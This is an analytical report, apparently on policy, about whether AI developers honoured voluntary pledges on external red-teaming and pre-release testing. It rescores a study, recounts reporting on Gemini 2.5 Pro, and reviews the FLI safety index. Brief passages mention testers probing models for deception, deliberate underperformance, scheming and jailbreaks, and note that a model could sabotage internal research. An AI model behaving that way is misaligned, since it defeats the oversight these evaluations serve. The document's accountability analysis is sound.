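Amazon's disclosure meets every part of the criterion. It describes the external teams' roles and activities and covers internal red-teaming under a separate heading. The testers were also domain experts, unlike most of the crowd in Las Vegas.

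These details come from a copy of the report dated June 2025, so Amazon may have added some of them after the cut-off. But the researchers' notes indicate that the main facts were probably already there in 2024. The researchers gave Amazon a point for reporting on societal risks and listed the topics as hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, which Amazon names in the same order in its sentence about ActiveFence's work. The researchers had apparently read the passage and used it for one indicator but overlooked it for another.

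ActiveFence (2025) also confirmed its involvement, writing in *How ActiveFence Helps Amazon Build Safer Models* that Nova underwent extensive red-teaming before deployment and that its team was a key partner in the work. This is a supplier's advertisement published after the cut-off, and the study's rules would have excluded it even if it had appeared earlier. It is still more corroboration than IBM or Salesforce had for their outside testing.

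Amazon should have passed. The correction raises Amazon's total from 66.7% to 70% and the number of companies that pass from eight to nine. Five of the seven July 2023 signatories now pass, compared with four of the eight that signed in September, so the gap between the two groups on this indicator grows from seven percentage points to 21. Microsoft is the only one of the six Frontier Model Forum members that still fails.

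Two of Amazon's other zeros look right. Its account of red-teaming does not mention self-replication, so its coverage is incomplete. Amazon also withholds most of the results, reporting that Deloitte asked 30 questions but not how the model answered them.

### The sixteen companies under two other rules

The count of eight depends on how much detail a company must give and which model the outsiders must have tested. The following rescoring, which does not appear in the study, is calculated from the researchers' notes and Amazon's Nova report.

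Under the looser rule, a company earns the point for any statement of outside testing, however brief, and companies keep the points the researchers gave them for the Challenge. The stricter rule still requires a description, and outsiders must also have tested the flagship itself.

| Company | Flagship | Evidence of outside testing | Study | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | Security researchers, bug bounty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
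| Amazon | Nova | Four named outside groups | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Biosecurity experts, the Challenge | 1 | 1 | Unclear |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence models | Projects with some external participants | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cohere | Command R+ | The Challenge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | Independent groups, the Challenge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | An outside firm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
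| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 | Commissioned experts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | External experts, the Challenge | 1 | 1 | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Capacity for external red-teaming | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | The Challenge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o1 | Expert network, o1 system card | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Palantir | AIP | None found | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salesforce | XGen | Two external exercises | 0 | 1 | 0 |
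| Scale AI | Donovan | The Challenge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | The Challenge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Passes** | | | **8** | **13** | **3 to 5** |

The pass rate ranges from 19% to 81% depending on the rule, and the study's own figure is 50%. Some individual scoring decisions are debatable. Under the looser rule, a scorer who counted Adobe's bug bounty would get 14 passes, and one who also counted Microsoft's unexplained role in the Challenge would get 15.

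It is unclear whether Anthropic and Meta pass the stricter rule, because the researchers' evidence doesn't show that the outside experts tested the flagship models. The source for Anthropic's biosecurity work dates from 2023, more than a year before the version of Claude that the researchers scored. Anthropic would probably pass if testing by the US AI Safety Institute counted.

Google and OpenAI pass in all three columns, while Adobe, Microsoft and Palantir fail in all three. For the other eleven companies, the result depends on the scorer's rule or, for Amazon, partly on the researchers' oversight.

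A scorer could also require testing of the flagship but accept a company's bare statement as proof. Apple and IBM would then pass along with Amazon, Google and OpenAI, because Apple's statement comes from the technical report on its flagship models and IBM's is about the Granite family. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI would fail, although the study ranks those four above Apple and IBM on the same evidence.

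### How much detail proves a testing programme

The researchers can defend their threshold by citing the pledge, in which the White House asked for a "detailed" regime. A reader can't tell from one sentence whether a company has such a regime, and any company can easily write that sentence, so giving a point for any mention would reward public relations. The threshold also encourages companies to disclose more. IBM could probably earn the point with a few paragraphs on what its contractor did, and the public would learn something from them. Wang and colleagues say that for the vaguest promises they awarded points at what they considered the minimum standard for public accountability, and describing the testers' work is a modest requirement.

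The argument for the looser rule is that the companies probably did the testing. A firm hired to attack Granite seems closer to "independent domain experts" than a conference crowd does. IBM and Salesforce made factual claims that an employee or contractor could expose if they were false, and confidentiality terms may explain why they gave no more detail. On this view, a company that tests but explains too little has failed at reporting, which seven of the study's indicators already cover. But the first commitment itself includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures. The looser rule also passes nearly every company, so it reveals little about how they differ.

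Supporters of the stricter rule can cite the words "all major public releases" and the study's practice of scoring the flagship wherever an indicator concerns a particular model or system. The first commitment is about red-teaming "models or systems", so the flagship seems the natural thing to check. Testing last year's model also can't show what this year's can do. However, companies often describe their outside testing as a programme that runs across several models, and a scorer who insists on a model's name may end up rewarding careful labelling. Some flagships may also never have been powerful enough to fall within the scope of the July 2023 pledge.

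The stricter rule is the closest of the three to what the companies promised, even though it checks only one release per company. The study's threshold is defensible for companies that hired their own testers, but not for the Challenge, where the researchers accepted an event in place of the description they required from IBM, Inflection, Apple and Salesforce.

More detail can also make a company's testing look less impressive. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) includes an assessment in the words of METR, a nonprofit that tests models. METR judged that the model did not cross Amazon's threshold for dangerous ability to automate AI research. It said it had relied mainly on benchmark scores and transcripts of the model's attempts at research tasks, all provided by Amazon. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that its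 tests had seriously understated the model's abilities. This is better evidence of outside involvement than anything the researchers credited to Cohere or Nvidia. But a bare statement about "external evaluation" would have hidden that METR mainly reviewed Amazon's own tests to reach its conclusion.

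## What journalists learned from companies and from single releases

Journalists can ask a company what a vague sentence means, which a scorer working only from documents can't do. They can then publish the answer or report that the company refused to give one. Some journalists asked all the early signatories about their whole record, while others kept asking about a single release until the company explained who had tested it and when.

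### Six replies to MIT Technology Review

For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), reporters asked the seven companies that signed the White House pledge in July 2023 what they had done in the year since. Inflection declined to comment. The other six all said that both insiders and outsiders red-team their models, but the examples they gave differed a good deal:

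- Anthropic said that experts at the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 before its launch. It had also let METR, the model-testing nonprofit, make an "initial exploration" of how well the model could act on its own.
- OpenAI said it tests with outside experts before launching new models. It also described an in-house team that looks for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
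- Microsoft said NewsGuard, an organisation that promotes journalistic standards, had helped it evaluate the risk of abusive deepfakes from its image generator.
- Google described internal red-teaming of Gemini on elections, societal risks and national security.
- Meta described evaluating Llama 3 for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation.
- Amazon, like Meta and Anthropic, mentioned working with Thorn, a nonprofit, on child safety.

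The reporters worked from the stricter wording of the White House fact sheet, which requires testing before release. In their account, only Anthropic and OpenAI clearly had outside experts do testing before a launch. Google's and Meta's examples include no named outsider, and Microsoft's has no date. MIT Technology Review still rated the companies' progress on testing "Good". It was praising the general push towards red-teaming and did not judge whether each company had tested in time.

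A study of company documents can miss what a company tells reporters. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft a failing score on external red-teaming, but five months before their cut-off, Microsoft had named an outside evaluator in its reply to reporters. That might not have changed the score, since the evaluator assessed deepfake risk, which isn't necessarily red-teaming, and did so for an image tool rather than the language model they scored.

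The magazine asked two outside experts to read the replies. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted independent researchers to get broader access to the companies' models. Rishi Bommasani, of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, objected that the companies had listed activities without showing that these had the desired effect. For example, he wanted to know how the work with Thorn reduced the risk to children.

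Bommasani also doubted whether the pledge had changed anything, because the companies might have taken the same steps without it. The timing gives this doubt some support. The White House had announced the Las Vegas event before any company signed, so some of the outside testing that later earned credit was already planned. A company that tests for its own commercial reasons still keeps its promise, but the government has gained little by asking for it. Judging whether the pledge made a difference would require knowing what each company did before July 2023, but the reporters had asked about the year after.

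Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley whom the magazine also interviewed, said that the companies "are essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Asking them directly does not remove that problem. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon for a statement on its progress under the White House pledge and a separate accord on AI in elections. It gave the company four weeks to reply, and a manager in the policy communications team promised a response. A statement written by a communications team with that much notice is close to another company document.

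### A harsher verdict, and Anthropic's own account

The newsletter Transformer consulted critics of the companies for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also published a year after the pledge, and put specific complaints to at least one company. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI developers for the project AI Lab Watch, said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the pledge's risk areas. A Meta spokesperson conceded that the company had no specific test for self-copying, but said it did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor.

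That exchange is more informative than the zero Wang and colleagues later gave Meta for coverage, because Transformer got the company to confirm that there was no such test. Whether the cyber test is an adequate substitute is a technical question, but both sides agree on what Meta did.

Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. The complaint most relevant to external testing came from Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, who said that even where companies claim comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders don't know what they tested for or what they found. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. That information came from a whistleblower, and a company would be unlikely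 to disclose it in a system card or through its press office. The Transformer article discloses that its writer's partner works at Google DeepMind.

Companies can also publish their own progress reports. In November 2024, Anthropic (2024) put up a web page on how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues considered the page a promising start. According to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, it covered 72 promises that the company had made over 16 months. Anthropic grouped its actions by theme because the pledges overlap, and it kept this arrangement when it updated the page on 23 July 2026. The phrase "meeting and working towards" makes scoring difficult because it doesn't separate the pledges Anthropic is meeting from those it is still working towards.

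The text on testing has a similar weakness. Anthropic lists internal and external red-teaming for deception, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems, but only among techniques it "may employ". When a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, asked how Anthropic tests its models, the company referred readers to the same web page, so a scorer who counted both documents would count one statement twice.

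A company can also edit the page that lists its commitments. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed several of the White House commitments from its page without notice. Hours after TechCrunch reported this, Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing where its progress aligned with them, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, a copy of the TechCrunch story. A scorer who checked the page that week might have concluded that Anthropic had dropped commitments it still held.

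### The dispute over early access for the British government

In 2024 journalists and politicians asked whether AI companies had broken a promise to let the British government test models before release. Establishing what the companies had promised proved as hard as establishing what they had done.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) traces the promise to May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to give his government access before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His officials were still working out what that meant. They asked for the model weights, but dropped the request when the companies refused. Officials also worried that companies might watch the tests on their own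 servers and adjust their models to pass. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information.

The next promise came from the Bletchley Park summit that November. Press reports describe an agreement there to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test models before deployment, but the official statement is much vaguer. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, join governments in recognising the importance of working together to test the next generation of models and accept that assessment should happen before and after deployment. No company promises in the statement to hand over an unreleased model. The government later described the outcome more firmly, welcoming "commitments from companies in attendance" to allow pre-deployment testing, according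 to an account on the UK Parliament website.

By February 2024, the companies were asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, China Daily reported, citing the Financial Times. Sources close to the companies stressed that the companies had no legal duty to delay a release. The institute's own progress report that month was more positive. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, the institute had begun pre-deployment testing for companies "such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind".

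In April, however, Politico found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before deployment and that only Google DeepMind had done so, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful model available to the public at the time, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules.

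The Bletchley statement gives Meta's argument some support. In it, each government recognises a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for Meta would mean the United States. But the statement also preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deploy the models, so it doesn't settle the matter in Meta's favour.

Politico's finding about Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the institute's February report. The institute may have tested some other Anthropic model or version, or "begun" may have meant that testing was being arranged. The AI Security Institute (renamed in 2025) published its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that May. In it, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The figure of one model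 is at least consistent with Politico's account. That model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME's sources later said the institute had tested before release.

The same month, a committee of MPs asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before deployment, the models it had failed to get, and any developer that had refused, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. They also asked whether developers had changed anything as a result. Tech Monitor quotes Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, as having no doubt that companies had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether the institute had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, and got no response.

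Readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter argued about whether the companies had made a promise. One suspected that the press had turned the vague summit session into a commitment. A contributor to the newsletter conceded that the details had never appeared in print, but noted that none of the companies had denied making a commitment when reporters asked. The contributor concluded that there had probably been an informal agreement and that the companies had broken its spirit, which seems about right. If Politico's reporting is accurate, the three companies fell short of what the government told Parliament, but nobody can show that they broke a written term.

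Access improved after the complaints, though perhaps not because of them. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 launch, and OpenAI did the same with o1. TIME reported that the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before release, and that the institute often withholds its results and whether companies acted on them. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recent agreements under which OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shared frontier models before deployment, and does not list Meta among them.

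The amount of access evaluators get also varies. Evaluators interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* thought current evaluation practices served companies' interests better than those of the public or regulators. For instance, without knowing what data a model was trained on, they could hardly tell whether it had dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to look for.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

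A year after Politico singled out Google DeepMind as the company that had given early access, Google released its most capable model without saying whether any government had seen it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to this omission in Fortune. The chronology below also draws on *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) for the reporting by TIME, which obtained Google's fullest answer, and on a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI.

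- **25 March 2025:** Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model with no model card. Within days it opens the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.
- **2 April:** A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release and that documentation is "forthcoming". The reply leaves out whether the British or American government institute has evaluated it.
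- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, tells TechCrunch that there is no report because the release is experimental. A model card will follow at the production launch.
- **16 April:** Google offers a "preview" version and publishes a model card, 22 days after the first release. The card does not mention outside testing.
- **28 April:** Google adds a 17-page document on specific evaluations. It refers to "third-party external testers" but doesn't name them.
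- **Late June:** Google publishes a longer technical report, again without the testers' names.
- **29 August:** PauseAI publishes a letter of complaint from British parliamentarians. Google tells TIME who tested the model.

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind, where Hassabis is chief executive, of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The accusation rested mainly on paragraph VIII, the promise to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. TIME and Fortune counted 60 signatories, and the letter's page now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

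Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. A spokesperson said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". TIME reported, citing Google, that the British institute received Gemini 2.5 only after its release on 25 March, though most readers of the spokesperson's statement in Fortune would assume the institute had tested it before then. Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME does not report when they got access, so some outsiders may have tested the model before release.

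The names took 157 days to appear, and they came out in an answer to a reporter. The strength of the accusation depends on which promise Google is supposed to have broken. Google could hardly argue that the model was out of scope, because it had advertised that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". In the Seoul text, however, companies promise to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and Google said it had done its own tests beforehand, so giving the British institute late access is hard to call a breach. The refusal to say whether any government was involved is a much clearer failure. Even a plain "no" would have satisfied paragraph VIII, but Google left a direct question about this unanswered from April to August.

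The parliamentarians were less careful about the dates. They wrote that a minimal model card appeared a month after the release, but it appeared after 22 days, and the fuller account of the evaluations came after a month. The error doesn't affect their argument about paragraph VIII, but it is a reason to check a campaign's account against the reporting, especially since PauseAI organised the letter and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures.

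### Whether an experimental launch is a release

Much of the dispute is about when Google was due to publish the model card. Doshi said that Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves it before the production launch. On this view, a model card published in March would have described an unfinished product. Google can also fairly say that it beat its own deadline, because it published the card with the preview in April rather than with the final version.

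Doshi's description of a limited release would fit a trial with a few hundred invited users, but Google had already opened the model to everyone with a free account when she gave it. Calling the model experimental also doesn't change the help it would give someone planning a cyberattack. PauseAI considers the April preview essentially the same model as the experimental one. If so, the public had been using the model that the card described for three weeks before Google published the card.

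In their letter, the parliamentarians proposed treating a model as deployed when it is publicly accessible. This definition fits the White House wording, "major public releases", better than Google's does, and it gives a scorer a date that anyone can check. However, companies would have to finish their documents before they could learn anything from a wide trial. Some might respond by keeping trials private, which is arguably what a cautious developer should do anyway. A month later, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups still worried about Google's "novel way to release new models".

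Even with an agreed release date, someone has to decide whether testing after release fulfils the pledge. The White House fact sheet rules it out, but the commitment itself does not, and the Bletchley statement calls for evaluation both before and after deployment. Testing a released model can find flaws to fix in the next version and show that a safeguard that held in the laboratory fails in use. But the main reason to get an outsider's opinion early is to inform the decision to release the model, and later testing can't do that. If the British institute had found something alarming in Gemini 2.5 Pro in April, the model would already have been available to hundreds of millions of people.

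Late disclosure is a lesser fault than late testing. If a company tests in February, launches in March and publishes in April, it had the results when it decided to launch, and only the public had to wait. Neither pledge sets a publication date, so on a literal reading a company that publishes three weeks late has still kept its promise. But until the report appears, outsiders can't tell the two faults apart. From 25 March to 28 April, they couldn't tell whether Google had commissioned thorough outside tests or none.

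Meeting the letter's other demands would close most of this gap. The signatories asked Google to publish a timeline for its safety reports and to state, for each release, which government agencies and independent parties were involved and exactly when they tested. Baroness Kidron, one of the signatories, said that voluntary promises only work if people know the timeline and who did the testing. With those dates, a scorer could score the pledge under either definition of release.

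### Other releases in 2025

Google's rivals had similar disputes that year, though reporters looked into them less closely.

| Release | Became public | Safety documentation | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February | Published 22 days later | It had done "rigorous safety testing" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | Model card after 22 days, first mention of outside testers after 34 | The release was experimental |
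| Llama 4 (Meta) | April | A short model card that safety researchers criticised | None reported |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April | OpenAI said it would publish none | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | None by 29 August | None reported |

OpenAI defended GPT-4.1 on scope rather than timing, arguing that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. This argument follows the text of the pledges quite closely, though Nolan presents the case as another example of a company pulling back on disclosure. A model that trails its own developer's best falls outside both the July 2023 pledge and the Seoul commitments, unless the scorer applies the fact sheet's broader promise. The argument does leave a large gap, because a model well behind the frontier can still reach a great many people.

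By the end of August, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which only the Seoul commitments cover. This was a longer delay than Google's. The complaint about Llama 4 was that its documentation was too brief. Reporters did not establish whether outsiders had tested the model in any of these four cases, so the cases provide evidence about disclosure but little about external testing itself.

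### One release or a yearly score

A scorer who opened Google's documents in December 2025 would have found a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a longer technical report and a mention of outside testers. Under a scheme like Wang and colleagues', which has no indicator for timing, the weeks of missing documentation would not have lowered Google's score. The scorer would also have missed the British institute's late access, because Google disclosed it to a magazine. Reporters found it because they kept asking about one model and compared each answer with the last.

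Inquiries of this kind tend to start when somebody notices that something is missing, while a system card published on launch day rarely makes the news. They therefore collect failures and are a poor guide to how often a company keeps its word. Attention is also uneven. Documentation for both Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 22 days after release, but only Google received a letter from parliamentarians. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because of its proximity, since DeepMind is headquartered in London.

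A yearly score is much better for comparing companies. Wang and colleagues asked the same thirty questions about Palantir and Salesforce as about Google, while most journalists ignored the smaller signatories. Asking the same questions of every company also makes a refusal to answer somewhat informative, which is one advantage of sending every developer the same survey, as the Future of Life Institute does for its index. When journalists ask only Google whether a government tested its model, Google's silence looks worse than that of companies nobody asked.

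## Indices graded by expert panels

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F on how responsibly they develop AI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI, sends every company the same survey and publishes the answers. A panel of outside experts reads those answers along with company documents and press reports, then decides the grades. The index has had four editions, published in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

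The survey answers are among the most detailed public statements of who tests these companies' models and on what terms. The grades are much less informative about external testing because each one also covers many other practices. For example, the institute found one vague sentence about Meta's outside testers in 2024 and found eight organisations named in 2026, but the panel gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment both times.

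### How evidence becomes a grade

For the 2026 edition, the institute chose companies mainly by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by whether the companies were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

The institute's staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. Each indicator is a heading under which staff list what they found about each company. It gets no separate score, unlike the indicators in Wang and colleagues' study, which are yes-or-no questions scored individually. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information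 sharing.

Seven panellists read the evidence and graded each company by domain, with an A worth 4.0 points and an F worth 0. The institute describes what each grade should mean, but each panellist decides how much weight to give the indicators, and not all panellists grade every domain. The institute averages the grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

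External testing before release is one of six indicators under risk assessment. If a panellist weighted the six equally, external testing would count for a sixth of that domain, or about 3% of the overall score. A company that went from the worst possible performance on it to an A would then gain only 0.11 points overall.

### The July 2026 results

| Company | Pledges signed | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment |
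|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | White House, Seoul | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | White House, Seoul (as Google) | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | White House, Seoul | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Seoul | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Neither | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | Seoul | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | Neither | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Seoul | F | 0.33 | F |

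The institute attributes OpenAI's lead in risk assessment to its broader set of evaluations and its work with a wide range of external testers. Two panellists praised OpenAI for covering the most risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research unaided. The lead is small, at less than 0.4 points, because all three top companies got a C+ in this domain, a grade that covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7.

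The overall letter grades are also less reliable than they look. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute's results chapter lists its grade as a C+ while the scorecard lists it as a C. Google DeepMind avoided a C- by 0.01 points. If one of the seven panellists had graded it a full letter lower in a single domain, its overall score would have dropped by about 0.02, enough to lower its grade to a C-.

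### What companies said about their testers

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the indicator for external testing covered "any information related to external model audits". Staff looked for the auditors' names, how deep their access was, how long they had and whether the company paid them. By 2026 the institute also told panellists to consider how independent the testers were, including where they work, whether they choose their own methods, how freely they can use the model and whether they can publish.

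The 2026 survey has 35 questions, down from 85 in the first edition, and seven of them are about external testing before release. (Their heading gives the number as six, perhaps because staff added one about independence.) Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such testing, so the other six did not apply to it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey. The remaining four companies answered as follows. A dash means the company left the question blank.

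| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model? | Two government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | The UK's AI Security Institute | Eight organisations, including Scale AI, Apollo Research and Irregular |
| What ties do they have to the company? | No financial ties for the government institutes and METR | It pays them, after checking their independence | – | – |
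| What was the deepest access? | A version without safety training or filters | The model with relevant safety filters off | – | A version without safety training or filters |
| What was the longest access? | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | – | – |
| Who can publish the findings? | Varies, but OpenAI must approve details of pre-release tests | It publishes its own summary | Testers, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also summarises | – |
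| How much could testers use the model? | More than the public, with a cap | More than the public, with a cap | – | More than the public, with a cap |
| Does the company keep logs of the tests? | Not if testers ask and it is feasible | No | – | – |

The survey form named older models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their answers were about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

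OpenAI gave the fullest account. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deceive its users or deliberately underperform on tests. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology, and Irregular tested its hacking skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested hacking, and OpenAI gave it unpublished details of the model's safeguards so that it could attack them harder. Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for prompts that would defeat those safeguards altogether.

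The survey defines an independent organisation as one with no financial or governance ties to the company, which makes the list much shorter. OpenAI named only three organisations as having no financial ties to it: the two government bodies and METR. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, because it lacked the capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment, so only the two government bodies remain. Google DeepMind pays its testers, so it might have had to answer "no" to the first question if it had applied the definition strictly.

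The institute counts payment as a limit on independence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say their payments don't depend on what testers find, and OpenAI adds that some testers decline the money. These assurances address the most direct pressure, but a tester that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. But if payment disqualified testers, companies could use only governments and organisations with other funding, and METR's answer shows how limited their time can be. The White House pledge doesn't rule out paid specialists.

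OpenAI lets outsiders publish anything they find by independently testing a released model, but they need its approval to disclose details of pre-release tests. Google DeepMind has the final say on the summary in its model cards. Anyone checking the pledge therefore learns about most pre-release testing from the developer or with its permission.

Asked separately about internal use, OpenAI said outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had begun using the model widely, while Meta said they finished before. In its summary, the institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this, which overlooks Meta's answer. The White House commitment covers "public releases", so OpenAI's order of events doesn't break it, but the institute is concerned that the period of internal use goes largely unassessed. OpenAI acknowledged in the survey that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range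 autonomy could plausibly sabotage research inside the company if inclined to.

Z.ai told the institute that no outsider had tested its flagship model before release, and the institute published the answer. That arguably meets the Seoul promise to explain what part outsiders play, but not the one on external red-teaming. The panel gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment, the same grade as three companies that had not returned the survey.

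A separate indicator measures whether outsiders check the company's own evaluations, as METR did for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite. The institute found no mention of such a review at any of the nine companies, which do not include Amazon.

### Six companies in 2024 and 2026

Six companies appear in both the first and the latest edition.

| Company | Outside testers, December 2024 | Outside testers, July 2026 | Risk assessment grade |
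|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | British and American government institutes, METR | British government institute | C+, then C+ |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, invited experts | Both governments' institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | C, then C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed groups, probably including the British institute | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | C, then C+ |
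| Meta | Unnamed experts | Eight named organisations | D+, then D+ |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | A NetEase company, independent experts | None | D+, then F |
| xAI | Surge, Scale AI | None found | F, then D- |

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic had set a benchmark for the industry by letting the British and American governments test its models before release. In 2026 it named only the British government's institute as a tester of Claude Opus 4.7, and a panellist complained of a "minimal external footprint". But counting testers can be misleading. The British institute checked the model for signs of misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals its developer didn't intend, and could read its full chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Anthropic mentioned only the hacking tests in its survey answer, so the survey alone would have understated the outside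 testing. Staff at the Future of Life Institute found the rest in the system card.

Meta reported a larger change. The 2024 evidence was a sentence in the Llama 3 paper about working with "internal and external subject-matter experts". In 2026 Meta said Scale AI had tested whether Muse Spark resists harmful requests, Handshake AI had tried to jailbreak it, and Apollo Research had looked for deception. Irregular tested the model's hacking skills, and four other organisations worked on biological risks, partly by helping to design tests and interpret the results.

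Meta's grade did not change, although under the institute's guidance, a D is only for companies with "no external review". The panel must have discounted this testing or marked Meta down for other reasons. One known gap is that Meta did not evaluate Muse Spark's ability to manipulate people.

xAI's record moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it told the institute that Surge and Scale AI had helped test its model for dangerous capabilities before release. Its average for risk assessment was nevertheless zero, so every panellist who graded it gave an F. By 2026 the evidence of outside testers had disappeared, but xAI had published some results of its own tests, and its grade rose to D-. Someone who used the grade to track external testing would conclude that xAI had improved.

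### Whether the grades measure promise-keeping

The pledges play almost no part in the grades. None of the 37 indicators in the latest edition is about the White House commitments. One, in the information-sharing domain, is about the Seoul commitments, but it concerns the promise to develop safety frameworks. The governance evidence in the first edition included an indicator called "Compliance to public commitments", but the latest edition has no such heading.

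The index also covers the wrong set of companies for checking whether these pledges were kept. The White House and Seoul pledges have 26 signatories between them, but the institute grades only seven companies. It leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which signed both pledges, and includes Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which signed neither.

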